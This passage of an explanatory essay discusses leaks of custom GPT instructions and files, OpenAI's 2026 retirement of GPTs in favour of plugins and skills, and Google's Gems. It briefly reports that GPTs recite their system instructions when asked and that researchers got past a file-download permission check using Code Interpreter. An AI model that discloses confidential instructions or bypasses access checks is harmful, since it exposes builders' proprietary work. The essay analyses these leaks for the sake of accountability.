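OpenAI deserves more blame for some leaks than for others. It had known since 2023 that outsiders could get file names and sizes from one part of its system, and it is hard to excuse that another part was still sending the same details more than a year later. Its failure to stop GPTs from reciting their instructions is easier to understand, since most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested on each of six companies' platforms also recited theirs.

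### Two views of OpenAI's conduct

Critics can argue that OpenAI left builders exposed. It invited people to share their expertise in its marketplace and promised to pay the successful ones. It hid their instructions from users, which made the instructions look private, but gave builders no way to filter a GPT's replies or find out that it had leaked. The forum user who described the file downloads concluded that OpenAI "doesn't seem to care at all".

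Shen and colleagues also consider the platform more responsible than the builder, though their argument there is about copyright. They write that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, obliges OpenAI to remove infringing files promptly, and that OpenAI's efforts are inadequate. More precisely, the law protects a platform from liability for its users' uploads if it removes infringing material promptly after a valid notice and meets certain other conditions. Publishers can send notices only about files they know of, and better secrecy for builders would have made pirated textbooks harder for them to find.

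In OpenAI's defense, one can argue that it never offered to keep instructions secret, and that a builder with real secrets should have stored them elsewhere. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, a builder asked how to protect proprietary data in a commercial GPT. Another forum user advised treating everything a custom GPT can access as public, and moving the private part behind an outside service that returns only the finished result.

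Suppose a builder has a formula for valuing used cars. If the formula is in the instructions, the model can repeat it. If the builder keeps it on their own server instead, the GPT sends the car's details through an action and receives only a price, so the model cannot recite the formula. A user could still learn something about it by asking for many prices.

That advice is sound, but many builders couldn't easily follow it. It requires writing a program and keeping a server running, and OpenAI had designed custom GPTs for people who don't program. Fewer than 3% of the popular GPTs in the February 2024 survey used actions.

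OpenAI is easier to defend on instructions than on files. It never promised to keep instructions secret, and no platform has shown that it can. For files, OpenAI had a permission check that was supposed to let only the builder download the originals. Shen and colleagues got around it on nearly every GPT they tested with Code Interpreter, so the protection failed by OpenAI's own standard, even if OpenAI had warned some builders in 2023 to expect downloads. OpenAI could also have added a sentence warning builders about instructions as plainly as it had warned them about files.

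### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would retire custom GPTs and encouraged builders to replace them with plugins. A plugin is a package of instructions, reference files and connections to outside services that a user adds to ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* describes how OpenAI phased out an earlier feature, also called plugins, in favour of GPTs.

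Pickaxe, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, published OpenAI's first schedule for Enterprise customers. Under that schedule, OpenAI would notify administrators on 11 September, end the creation of new GPTs on 25 September and retire existing ones on 11 December. OpenAI later gave 26 October as the end date for creation but kept the December date for standard retirement. People can also no longer create or publish new GPTs on OpenAI's personal plans, including the paid ones.

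Customers with an approved deferral and workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have longer, until 11 February 2027, according to OpenAI's page on managing GPTs. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide last checked against the companies' pages on 4 December 2026, gives 28 February instead. OpenAI has probably extended the deadline.

OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the retirement affects every ChatGPT plan, although the detailed dates are for Enterprise customers and exceptions may vary by plan. A public GPT created in an affected Enterprise workspace retires with that workspace's other GPTs, even for people who use it from a personal account. Blanco (2026) warns in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that links to retired GPTs will lead to inaccessible pages.

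OpenAI's stated reason is that plugins combine reusable instructions with the tools and information a task needs. *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* (França, 2026) also describes a move to a system built around plugins. OpenAI doesn't mention leaks, and they would be an odd reason for the change, since a model using a plugin still has to read the builder's instructions.

Different parts of a GPT have different fates:

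| Part of the custom GPT | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill, a set of instructions that ChatGPT uses when a task calls for it |
| Knowledge files | Become reference files in the plugin |
| Connected apps | Move into the plugin as apps |
| Custom actions | Don't move, so the builder has to rebuild them |

*Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά* (Koumpouras, 2026) describes what happens to the first three, and Pickaxe reports that builders must rebuild custom actions separately. Builders who kept their secrets behind an action, as security-minded users had advised, therefore have more work than those who put everything in the instructions.

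After migration, the old GPT keeps working until its retirement date, but nobody can edit it. The new plugin starts out private, so strangers can't question it until the builder shares it. OpenAI warns that people who could use a public GPT won't necessarily have access to its replacement. A thread about "access concerns" over the migration had drawn 112 replies on OpenAI's community forum by 18 November.

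### Whether users can read a shared plugin

If everyone who installs a plugin can open its instructions and files, OpenAI will have replaced custom GPTs, whose secret instructions and files often leaked, with plugins that don't keep theirs secret. OpenAI's documentation only partly supports the idea that they can. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users to select a plugin and review its description, skills, apps and setup requirements. It doesn't specify whether they see the full text of each skill or just a name and summary, or whether they can open the reference files. It states that access to a shared plugin doesn't include permission to edit it, but users may still be able to read text they can't edit.

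Some people can certainly get a skill's full text. Workspace administrators can download skills their colleagues create, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also advises people to review skills from outside sources before uploading them, because they can contain instructions, files and code, which implies that the people uploading them can read the contents.

Plugins can also be shared as ordinary files. Users with the right permissions can upload one as a ZIP archive, and administrators can import collections of them from GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone who receives the archive or can open the GitHub collection can read the instructions without prompting a model to reveal them. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a plugin as a folder of files with a manifest, a file listing what the package contains, and points to three complete public examples.

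A person who installs a plugin from ChatGPT's directory may see less. The personal blog post *Codex plugins, visually explained* reports that users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can inspect a plugin's contents on its details page. But it doesn't establish that users can read every skill and reference file in full, or that ChatGPT works the same way.

Builders would be wise to assume that users can read anything in a shared plugin. Even if the directory displays only a summary, a user could try to extract a skill's instructions in the chat.

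Users would benefit from being able to read an application's instructions, as Willison argued about GPTs in 2023. The case is stronger for a plugin, which may be able to act in a user's email or work accounts.

OpenAI warns plugin developers to "keep secrets out of plugin files and archives". The surrounding text concerns login credentials, so "secrets" here probably means passwords and access keys, not prompts. Builders had needed such a warning before, since a few of the prompts Yang and colleagues extracted contained access keys.

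### Google's Gems

Google also plans to replace Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs, which are customised versions of its Gemini assistant, with skills. According to Comms With AI, Google says that this will be complete no sooner than 1 March 2027 for businesses and 1 June 2027 for education, so the March 2027 date given in some reports is only the earliest possible one for businesses. Until then Gems still work, although Google moved them to the Gemini app's settings on 17 November 2026.

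Google and Microsoft both build their skills on the SKILL.md file format, and Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude now accept skill files. A shared format makes it easier for builders to move their instructions between companies' assistants, and for anyone who receives the file to reuse them.
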